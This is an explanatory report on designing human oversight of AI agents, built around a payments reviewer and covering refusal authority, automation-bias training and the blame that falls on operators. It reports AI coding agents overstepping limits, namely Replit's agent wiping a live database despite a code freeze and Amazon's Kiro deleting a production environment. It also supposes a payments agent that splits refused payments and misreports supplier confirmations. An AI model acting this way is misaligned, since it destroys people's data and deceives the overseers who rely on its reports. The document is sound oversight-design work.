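Suppose the reviewer refuses the £48,000 transfer. The written procedure gives them that right, but the supplier complains, the client's account manager rings the head of payments, and the head of payments releases the money. Somebody needs the power to correct a mistaken refusal, but the head of payments is responsible for paying on time and has learned nothing new about the bank account.

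A refusal also has to stop the agent from acting. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that deployers must build the authority to say no into the system. They give the example of a 2025 trial of Replit's coding agent. The user, Jason Lemkin, had told the agent not to touch live data and had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. On the ninth day the agent wiped a database with records on more than 1,200 executives. The freeze was only an instruction, so the agent could still write to the database. Withdrawing that permission would have prevented the deletion.

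A software setting can take away a reviewer's time to investigate. The policy may let the reviewer hold a payment for as long as necessary, but if the software approves requests automatically after four hours, a fraudulent payment can go through because the supplier's office is closed for the afternoon and the reviewer can't check with anyone there. Sometimes reviewers have time in theory but don't use it, as with the 1.2-second denials at Cigna. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reports that on 30 October patients asked the California court to let them represent a class of 3 million.

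A company can penalise delay without a disciplinary rule against it. It might promise that nobody will suffer for refusing a payment, but pay reviewers a bonus for clearing the queue by five o'clock. A reviewer who missed that deadline because they spent 40 minutes tracing a supplier would lose the bonus for doing the job properly.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which deals with single outputs, from systemic oversight, which changes the system or the way people work with it. A reviewer who refuses ten fraudulent changes of bank details has stopped those ten, but the agent will keep accepting such emails until someone changes its rules. Though an escalation route is often just an email address, it has to reach someone who can change those rules and will reply.

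Reviewers cannot halt the agent if it finishes before they act. Medsker and Virmani describe an incident in December 2025 in which Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, was supposed to fix a fault in a cloud service. Instead, it deleted and rebuilt the live environment, causing a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon's two-person approval rule covered its engineers but not the agent. Amazon blamed the engineer's permissions, which were broader than they should have been. At the payments company, a stop button might block new proposals but let an approved batch go to the bank at midnight. The company can test this by pressing the button on a quiet day and checking which payments still go through.

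### The nH Predict lawsuit

A lawsuit against the American health insurer UnitedHealth Group concerns a more direct penalty for disagreeing with a machine. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages care for people who have left hospital and have Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run alternative to the public insurance for older Americans. Its program, nH Predict, compares each patient with six million others in a database to estimate how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing facility.

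Patients and bereaved families sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. His insurance covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, published by HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

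The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company set targets to keep stays within 1% of the days that nH Predict projected, and that it disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the projections, even when a patient needed longer. On a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If the target applied to an average across many patients, staff could have given some patients extra days, but only if others left earlier than projected. The plaintiffs took these claims from a 2023 investigation by the health news site STAT, which drew on accounts from staff. No court has decided whether the claims are true.

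UnitedHealth Group denied both allegations on 4 September in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). It had given a fuller account in February in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), which said that naviHealth does not use nH Predict to deny care. According to the company, about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, physical therapists and other licensed staff, can approve care but cannot deny it. If they can't establish that care is medically necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 doctors, who apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on the tool. Coordinators use nH Predict to plan a patient's discharge and to help set dates for reviewing the case, although they ultimately decide the schedule.

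On this account, coordinators have real authority, since they can approve another week of care if they think the patient needs it. But this does not fully answer the plaintiffs, because the pressure they allege would fall on the coordinators, who decide whether to approve more care or refer the case to a doctor. Even if doctors decided every referred case independently, the tool could still influence which cases were referred and when. Whether it did depends largely on how naviHealth treated coordinators who departed from its projections.

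The plaintiffs may now be able to find out. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce evaluation, pay and disciplinary documents for post-acute care coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017 (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026). She refused the plaintiffs' request for the disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees, and left the question of whether nH Predict decides coverage for later in the case. Any deployer should expect its bonus scheme to become evidence in the same way if a client claims that reviewers were not free to refuse.

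Judge John Tunheim narrowed the lawsuit in February 2025, dismissing most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims continue. Both depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The judge has not yet certified a class. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), issued by the magistrate judge in May, set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the plaintiffs to request certification and a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. At a hearing on 1 September, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) extended one of the plaintiffs' deadlines and told both sides to propose other new dates, so the trial may come later.

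### Stopping a production line

For decades, other kinds of work have given people a protected way to refuse. In Toyota's factories, a worker who sees a fault pulls a cord above the line. A team leader comes to help, and the line stops only if they can't fix the fault before the car leaves that worker's station. Kazuhiro Mishina reported in a 1992 Harvard Business School case study of Toyota's Kentucky plant that a worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times per shift on average, and that one of those pulls typically stopped the line.

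Most pulls caused little disruption because help arrived before anything stopped. A payments company could copy this by giving reviewers a "hold" button that calls a colleague, separate from the "refuse" button. Reviewers might then raise doubts that would not have been strong enough to make them refuse.

The best evidence on what such a system changes comes from a car factory in Fremont, California. Former workers told the radio programme *This American Life* in 2010 that under General Motors they did not dare stop the line. The plant closed in 1982 and reopened two years later as a joint venture with Toyota, with many of the same workers and Toyota's methods, including the cord. In *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990), Womack, Jones and Roos put the reopened plant's defects at 45 per 100 cars in 1987, the same as at a Toyota plant in Japan, compared with 130 at a General Motors plant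 in Massachusetts. Toyota also changed the training, teamwork and plant layout, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the cord.

### Challenging a captain

Airlines had to persuade junior crew to use a power they already partly had. In December 1978 a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing gear problem, and ten people died. The crew had mentioned the fuel but had not insisted. In 1981 United introduced training, now called crew resource management, that teaches junior crew to state a concern plainly and repeat it if the captain doesn't respond, and teaches captains to invite challenges. US regulators later made such training compulsory for airlines.

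The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major accidents involving flight crew error between 1978 and 1990 and found that in 31 of them crew members had failed to monitor or challenge one another properly. The evidence that training solves the problem is less clear. Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies in 2001 and found that crews liked the training, learned from it and generally behaved differently in simulators or on flights, but they could not establish an effect on safety. Accidents are so rare that such an effect would be difficult to detect.

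Pilots also rarely use a formal right to stop. Many airlines let either pilot call for a go-around, which means abandoning a landing and trying again, and promise not to punish anyone for it. Airline rules generally require one if the aircraft is too fast, too high or otherwise not properly set up. The Flight Safety Foundation, an industry research body, reported in 2017 that pilots made only about 3% of the required go-arounds. Most of the landings they continued were safe, which probably taught them that the rule was stricter than necessary. A payments reviewer could learn the same lesson each time a changed account turns out to be genuine.

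### Nurses who refuse an assignment

Texas law lets nurses refuse to do something that would breach professional rules, and bars employers from retaliating. A nurse who believes in good faith that an assignment would breach their duty to a patient can also invoke "safe harbor", which means asking in writing for a committee of other nurses to review it. The nurse can often carry on with the assignment in the meantime, and the state licensing board can't discipline them for accepting it. New Mexico passed a similar law in 2019.

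It is hard to know how often nurses use safe harbor, partly because the committees' proceedings are confidential. Its effect on patients is also uncertain. An understaffed ward stays understaffed while the committee deliberates, so the law protects the nurse's licence more reliably than it protects the patient. The company can protect both the reviewer and the client in a payments queue, because a disputed transfer can stay blocked until somebody investigates it.

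### The cost of too many refusals

A finance director might object that a reviewer who is completely free to refuse has every reason to do so too often. Nobody will blame the reviewer for blocking a payment, but the supplier will be left waiting for its money and may stop deliveries. Caution can also be dangerous. The Flight Safety Foundation found that about one in ten reported go-arounds (aborted landings) had a potentially hazardous outcome. Gaube and colleagues say that good oversight should also reduce the risks that human intervention introduces.

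The company cannot work out from complaints how many refusals were wrong. The plaintiffs in the nH Predict case claim a 90% error rate, but HEALTH CARE un-covered explains that this is the share of challenged denials that were reversed. It also reports that Medicare Advantage insurers as a whole denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. If a successful appeal means that the denial was wrong, then at least about 10% of all denials were wrong (0.12 × 0.8). If every denial that nobody appealed was also wrong, the figure would be about 98%.

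The payments company can do better by auditing a random sample of decisions. Suppose reviewers refuse 75% of the 3.6 harmful requests in the sorted queue each day and 5% of the 96.4 others. They would stop 2.7 harmful payments and 4.8 legitimate ones. An auditor who checked only refusals would find that nearly two-thirds were mistakes and might tell reviewers to refuse less. But if each harmful payment loses £5,000 on average, the refusals prevent £13,500 of losses a day, so they are worthwhile unless a wrongly blocked payment costs more than about £2,800. The auditor also needs to check approvals, about 1% of which would be harmful.

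Random checks of approvals would rarely turn up a harmful payment, so seeded tests are still the better way to measure how many reviewers miss. There are only about 38 refusals a week, so somebody can follow up each one with the supplier and record how long the delay lasted and what it cost.

Auditing can also discourage refusals if reviewers know that somebody will question each one. To reduce that risk, the company can audit a mix of approvals and refusals and hide the reviewer's decision from the auditor, who decides each request from the information the reviewer had. But an audit can't count every cost, such as the higher prices a supplier quietly charges after a third late payment.

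### Signs that the authority is nominal

A low refusal rate proves little about authority, but other records are more informative.

| Sign | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Managers reverse refusals without new evidence | The reasons given in the override log |
| Refusals fall near a payment deadline or the end of a bonus period | The refusal rate by day |
| Refusing takes much longer than approving | The number of clicks and required fields for each |
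| Reviewers who refuse most leave the queue | Rotas and transfer records |
| Escalations go unanswered | The time to the first reply |
| Nobody knows whether the stop button works | The date and result of the last test |

Some of these have innocent explanations. A reviewer who refuses a lot may change roles because they were promoted, and honest suppliers may send more routine invoices at the end of the month. The company should ask the reviewers themselves, preferably through somebody who does not manage them.

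### Terms for the payments reviewer

The job description could include the following terms.

1. The reviewer may hold or refuse any payment without asking anyone. The payment system blocks it, along with any other payment to the same account.
2. Only the head of fraud, who has no targets for paying on time, may reverse a refusal, and only after recording evidence that the reviewer did not have.
3. A hold never turns into an approval because time has run out. After two working days, it passes to a second investigator.
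4. The reviewer may stop the agent at any time, including payments that are approved but not yet sent. Somebody else must decide to restart it.
5. A named manager with the power to change the agent's rules replies to escalations within an hour. If nobody replies, the payment stays blocked.
6. The company will not discipline, reassign or pay less to anyone for a refusal made in good faith, even a mistaken one. It may act if a reviewer repeatedly skips the required checks.

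The sixth term needs its second sentence, since otherwise a reviewer could refuse everything without phoning anybody.

The bonus scheme should not reward the number of requests cleared, the speed of review or agreement with the agent. It also should not pay for each refusal, which would encourage wrongful blocks. Some reward for accuracy is reasonable, since higher pay for correct answers reduced over-reliance in the maze experiments. The company should base the accuracy bonus on the whole team's seeded tests, because one person's tests are too few to be reliable. It could base individual bonuses on whether, in a sample of requests, the reviewer phoned the number on file and recorded the answer, whatever they then decided.

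The same limits should apply to the reviewers' manager. If the manager's bonus depends on paying suppliers on time, the pressure will reach the reviewers even if their own contracts contain nothing about speed.

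## Training reviewers to resist automation bias

A payments reviewer who has enough time, a clear screen and full authority may still approve the £48,000 transfer because the agent proposed it. Employers usually respond to this risk with training, which can mean four things.

| Kind of training | What a payments reviewer would do |
|---|---|
| Warning about the bias | Hear that people tend to accept a machine's proposals too easily |
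| Teaching how the system fails | Learn that this agent believes emails about bank details and may split a refused payment in two |
| Practising on failures | Decide on copies of frauds that the agent once proposed, and find out straight away which ones they missed |
| Keeping up the underlying skill | Check invoices and supplier records without the agent's help |

Warning reviewers about automation bias takes almost no time or money, and a company that treats the EU AI Act's awareness duty as a formality may do nothing more. Practice and unaided work take up reviewers' time every week, so a deployer needs to know how much they help.

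### Warnings and instructions

Psychologists began testing warnings in the 1990s, when airlines were automating their cockpits. Skitka studied two kinds of error in *Automation*, a report for NASA. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine gave no alert. They make a commission error when they follow a machine's wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. Approving the £48,000 transfer when the screen shows a changed account is a commission error. Missing a changed account because the software that flags changes has broken down is an omission error.

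Skitka had 80 students keep a simulated aircraft on course while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that told them when to press a button. They knew the gauges were always right and the aid was not. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction at another six. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions.

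On average, those students guessed that the aid's instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Reviewers may therefore already believe that the agent makes mistakes before anyone warns them.

A second experiment tested remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Skitka told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and another that they must. A third group heard that they must check and also learned about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. The first group followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59.

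Explaining the errors reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the ordinary instructions, but had no effect on omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Ordering people to check made no reliable difference to either kind of error, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction or putting a second person beside the first. The journal article *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) also reports the crew comparison.

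This is a decent effect for an explanation that took a few minutes, but the students who heard it still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. They started the test almost immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted a week. The result for the "must check" group is discouraging for a payments company whose only safeguard is a written rule to phone the supplier.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found automation bias in novices and experts, and in teams as well as individuals. It concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent this bias. It also concluded that simple practice cannot overcome complacency, which appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. This is compatible with Skitka's result, because her explanation reduced one kind of error without eliminating it.

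### Courses about AI

Modern AI courses last much longer than Skitka's briefing. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, registered a randomised trial of physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a study from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For 22 of them, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. That group scored 73.3% on average for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8.3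 to 19.7. The group given errors also chose the right diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

If the errors did harm only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 23 points (2 × 11.6). Consulting the advice was optional, but about 70% of the physicians did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The trial is good evidence that 20 hours of training does not make professionals immune to wrong advice. Every participant had been trained, so the trial cannot show whether the training helped. An untrained group might have done just as badly, or much worse.

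Questionnaires taken after a course can also mislead the employer. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who played the part of a language model in training scored higher on a test of AI literacy than a control group (55.22 against 51.44). The two groups did not differ reliably on the two questions about AI persuasion, one on recognising it and one on its influence. A payments company's reviewers could likewise score higher after a course and still accept the agent's claims just as readily.

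*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial in which 72 physicians with AI training worked on six cases, again with errors in three of the recommendations. Half of them also saw on screen ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other AI models. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9. They saw the extra information while deciding, when a course taken months earlier is easiest to forget. A payments company should be cautious about copying the traffic light, because one fraudulent email could deceive all three models.

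Knowing about AI in general is also different from knowing how a particular system goes wrong. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the jet as an enemy missile, and its operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Ministry of Defence's investigation found that their training had focused on generic threats and taught them too little about identifying false alarms.

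No experiment seems to have isolated the effect of teaching people a system's specific failures. The case for doing so at the payments company rests on common sense. A reviewer who knows that the agent sometimes reports a supplier's confirmation when it has only an email will know to check that claim.

### Practising on failures

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared only warning people that an automated aid can fail with also letting them experience failures in training. The researchers recruited 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded, to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system over two four-hour sessions. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half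 of the students, the aid also missed two of ten faults in training, and a trainer told them how well they had detected the faults.

In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid worked correctly for the first nine faults. It then missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| | Warned only | Warned and practised |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to notice the first missed fault in time | 80% | 18% |
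| Failed to notice the second missed fault in time | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Practice greatly reduced omission errors the first time the aid missed a fault. By the second time, the students who had only heard the warning had caught up, apparently because they had now seen the aid fail. Payments reviewers rarely see such a failure so soon.

Practice on missed faults did not make students less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. In an earlier study by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, summarised by Bahner and colleagues, wrong diagnoses during training led people to check diagnoses more thoroughly, but not to monitor the system more closely when there was no alarm. People seem to learn to distrust the specific function that failed during training. If the payments company trains its reviewers only on missing alerts, it can't expect them to become more sceptical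 of the agent's proposals.

A fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all the information they needed to prove it wrong. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes this as looking without seeing. Similarly, a reviewer could open the supplier's history, have the old account number on the screen and still approve the transfer. The paper also found that experiencing a failure affected people's behaviour more strongly than a run of correct advice did.

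These experiments used small groups of students in a laboratory. The difference between 80% and 18% is large even for 23 people, but Bahner and colleagues ran the test on the same day as the practice.

### Why experience does not reliably protect

An alternative to training novice reviewers is to use experienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that tested whether experience protects against automation bias. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

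| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally when the advice was good. Experience helped when the advice was wrong, but even the most experienced radiologists were then wrong more than half of the time. The study probably exaggerates the danger in ordinary clinics, because it used no real AI system and its suggestions were wrong much more often than a useful product's would be.

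*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring and found a smaller advantage for the tutors. When the AI gave a wrong label without an explanation, the tutors were also wrong in 66% of cases and the public in 75.5%. In medicine, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI advice more often than others.

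An experienced reviewer can recognise an error but may not look for one because of automation bias. An accounts clerk with 20 years' experience may know that a supplier would never change banks by email and still not read the line that mentions the email. Experience with a reliable system can also make reviewers complacent. The radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions in a row, and a payments reviewer with the sorted queue sees about 96 legitimate requests a day.

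Code reviewers may show this effect over a longer period. Yu and colleagues found that repeat reviewers of AI agents' code asked for changes in 11.2% of their earlier reviews and 5.6% of their later ones. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth. Improvements in the agents could explain some of this change, but there is no sign in these figures that practice without feedback makes reviewers stricter.

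A little knowledge of AI can make people over-confident. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran an online experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with or without advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Automation bias appeared among people with a little knowledge and levelled off among those who knew the most. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with limited skill overestimate themselves.

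Horowitz and Kahn measured how much participants already knew about AI and did not vary it experimentally, so the pattern may reflect other differences between the groups. The participants were also members of the public doing a single short task. If the pattern holds for reviewers, a brief introduction to AI could do harm by turning cautious novices into people who know just enough to trust the machine too much.

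### Losing the skill that review depends on

Lisanne Bainbridge, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), argued that automation takes away the practice operators need to step in when it fails. The better the system works, the less often they practise, so the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training. Before the AI Act, the European Parliament similarly warned, as quoted by Laux and Ruschemeier, that people in the loop may miss opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills.

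The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four centres in Poland that began using AI to highlight possible growths. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

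The study was observational, so the patients in the two periods may have differed, and a heavier workload could have made the doctors less thorough. Three months is also a short time for a skill to fade, so the doctors may instead have started to rely on the highlighting to direct their attention, a habit that could be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge.

Pilots' skills have declined unevenly. In 2014 Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks usually handled by automation, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising a failed instrument. The researchers suggested that pilots keep those abilities if they actively follow the flight while the automation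 is on. In the laboratory, Manzey and colleagues found that people who had used the most highly automated of three aids had problems when they returned to working by hand.

These findings do not settle how much skill a payments reviewer could lose. The decisive check on a changed bank account is a phone call, which takes little skill. But a good reviewer also notices things that no rule covers, such as an invoice twice the usual size for the season, and learned to do so by matching invoices for years. Reviewers hired after the company began using the agent may never have learned this. The company should worry about them at least as much as about its experienced reviewers, although the studies of skill loss tested people who were already experts.

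### A programme for the payments reviewers

No published trial seems to have tested training for people who approve AI agents' actions, so the company has to borrow from aviation, medicine and experiments with students. The intervals below are guesses, because none of the experiments above tested how long an effect lasts.

| Part | Content | Frequency | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing | The two kinds of error, with examples from the queue | 30 minutes at the start, then every six months | One experiment with students, tested straight away |
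| The agent's failures | Every known way in which this agent has misled a reviewer | One hour at the start, then 15 minutes after each incident or change of model | No trial |
| Practice | Copied cases, with the answer straight after each decision | 20 cases at the start, then 20 minutes a week | Small laboratory experiments |
| Unaided work | Invoices and account changes, judged from the original documents | One hour a week | Indirect, from colonoscopy and flying |

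The practice cases should include both kinds of error. In some, the agent should propose a fraudulent payment and give a plausible reason. In others, the usual warning about a changed account should be missing. At least half of the cases should be legitimate, so that reviewers also learn when to approve. Some people open a supplier's history without taking in what it shows, so reviewers should name the fact that decided each case before they learn the answer.

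Reviewers could practise working unaided by deciding some real requests before they see the agent's proposal. This would keep them thinking cases through for themselves, which Casner and colleagues suspected had preserved pilots' judgement. It might also give the company a second opinion independent of the agent's reasoning.

Practice and unaided work would take each reviewer 80 minutes a week. For two reviewers, that is 32 of the 576 minutes they can usefully work each day, and it would raise the share of time they are busy from 87% to 92%. By the queueing formula used earlier, the average wait for a decision would rise from about 15 minutes to about 29. Without extra cover, reviewers will have less time for each request, which could cancel the benefit of the training. The third person the company trains to cover absences could take over the queue during these sessions.

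To find out whether the programme worked, the company can compare the catch rate on seeded tests before and after it. The number of tests needed in each period, for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the catch rates before and after, and 7.84 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Detecting a rise from 60% to 75% takes about 149 tests in each period. At three a day, that is ten weeks before the training and ten weeks after. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% would take nearly 1,470 tests in each period, or almost two years. A company of this size can therefore confirm a large improvement but will never know about a small one.

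The company should plant tests at the same rate in both periods, because a higher rate could make reviewers more alert. If possible, it should also train one reviewer ten weeks before the other, because if both improved at the same time, that would suggest a cause other than the training.

Four further comparisons would make the result more informative.

1. Count the tests with a missing warning separately from those with a wrong proposal, since practice in the spacecraft experiment improved only the matching kind.
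2. Leave one type of fraud out of the training, such as a duplicate invoice with a new reference number, and plant it afterwards. If reviewers catch only the types they practised, they have memorised examples.
3. Track refusals of legitimate payments, in case the reviewers have only become more suspicious.
4. Repeat the measurement after three and six months, and use the results to set the interval between refreshers.

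If reviewers get better at catching problems the system didn't flag but still accept wrong proposals, more of the same training is unlikely to help. The company should then spend the money on safeguards that don't depend on a reviewer's alertness, such as an "approve" button that stays locked until somebody records a call.

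## Who gets blamed when an approved step causes harm

Even well-trained reviewers will approve some harmful payments. If the payments company's two reviewers caught 75% of them, they would still let through almost one a day. When a client loses money this way, the reviewer's name is in the approval log, and the company, the client and the press may blame that person without looking for other causes.

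### Elish's two accidents

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash, the operator of an automated system protects the technology by absorbing the blame when the system fails. Designers, managers, regulators and software share control of the system, but the nearest person tends to get the blame.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Maintenance workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water. The reactor shut itself down, but a relief valve jammed open and more water drained away. Backup pipes could not replace it because somebody had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, so they inferred it from another tank.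 Because that tank stayed full, they thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted.

Less than two weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed human error in a front-page headline. But a clogged pipe had been causing trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor. They had also told workers to take shortcuts when testing the valves. A presidential commission described these systemic problems, but still said that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

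Her other case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots without its usual protection against stalling. One pilot raised the nose, which makes a stall worse, while the other pushed it down. Neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The stall warning had also stopped because the aircraft's angle was so extreme that the computer rejected the reading. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back.

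Airbus already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft. American headlines concentrated on the pilots. Elish thinks aviation rules encourage this focus. US regulations make the captain directly responsible for the aircraft, even though computers do most of the flying. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover goes badly, the failure counts as the pilot's.

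Elish's evidence for how people assign blame is mostly press coverage. She says she is writing about public perceptions, particularly in America, not about legal liability. The operators and pilots made serious mistakes, and the official investigations also criticised design and training. So the two cases are good evidence that early coverage simplifies the causes of an accident, but weaker evidence that the people it blamed deserved less blame.

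Elish also describes a case in which the press blamed the software rather than the operators. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, each time with a technician operating it. She points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, and that the technicians had no way to see the malfunction. The payments reviewer is easier to blame than those technicians, because the supplier's history would have shown the changed account. Anyone looking back at the £48,000 transfer can say that the reviewer should have opened that history.

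### The Uber test car

Elish's article opens with the death of Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed her as she walked her bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel as the safety driver. The car carried on unless she intervened, so unlike a payments reviewer, she did not have to approve anything.

Vasquez had been operating the car for about 19 minutes, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator. The safety magazine ISHN reports that investigators found she had been watching a television show on her phone, which she denied when they interviewed her. Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019) reports that the car detected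 Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but did not identify her as a pedestrian. At 39 miles an hour, the speed at impact, a car covers nearly 100 metres in that time. Investigators concluded that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's failings as contributing factors, including poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its safety drivers and no adequate way of dealing with their complacency. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. A few months before the crash, it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Its managers could check recordings of safety drivers but rarely did. The agency's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation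 that had not made safety its top priority, as quoted in Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019).

Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. In March 2019, Arizona prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. They later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which ABC15, a Phoenix television station, says carried at least a year in prison. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash* says that Uber reportedly settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

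Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, because she had a brake pedal and a steering wheel, and watching a show while supervising a car is careless. But Visual Expert, a website on human factors, notes that even short spells of monitoring a highly automated car reduce vigilance. It calls the agency's conclusions "highly surprising" because the agency accepted that research and still ranked the driver's lapse above the company's decisions. The criminal outcome supports Elish better than the finding on cause does. The investigators blamed both Vasquez and Uber, but only Vasquez was convicted, probably in part because prosecutors can more easily prove what one person did with a phone than show that a series of management decisions was a crime.

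### Five forms of blame

A reviewer who approves a harmful step could face five different consequences, and they fall on different people.

| Form of blame | Who decides | Who usually bears it | Risk to the payments reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil damages | Courts, or the parties in a settlement | The employer | Low |
| Dismissal | The employer | An employee close to the error | Probably the highest |
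| Professional discipline | A licensing body | Licensed professionals | None, for an unlicensed clerk |
| Prosecution | Prosecutors | Someone whose own conduct fits an offence | Very low without dishonesty |
| Publicity | The press and the company | Anyone they name | Low outside the company |

In the foreclosure scandal, too, GMAC and the other mortgage companies paid the money, while the national press named Jeffrey Stephan, who had signed GMAC's affidavits. A payments reviewer is much less likely to be prosecuted than Vasquez was, because carelessness can be a crime when it kills somebody but usually isn't when it loses money.

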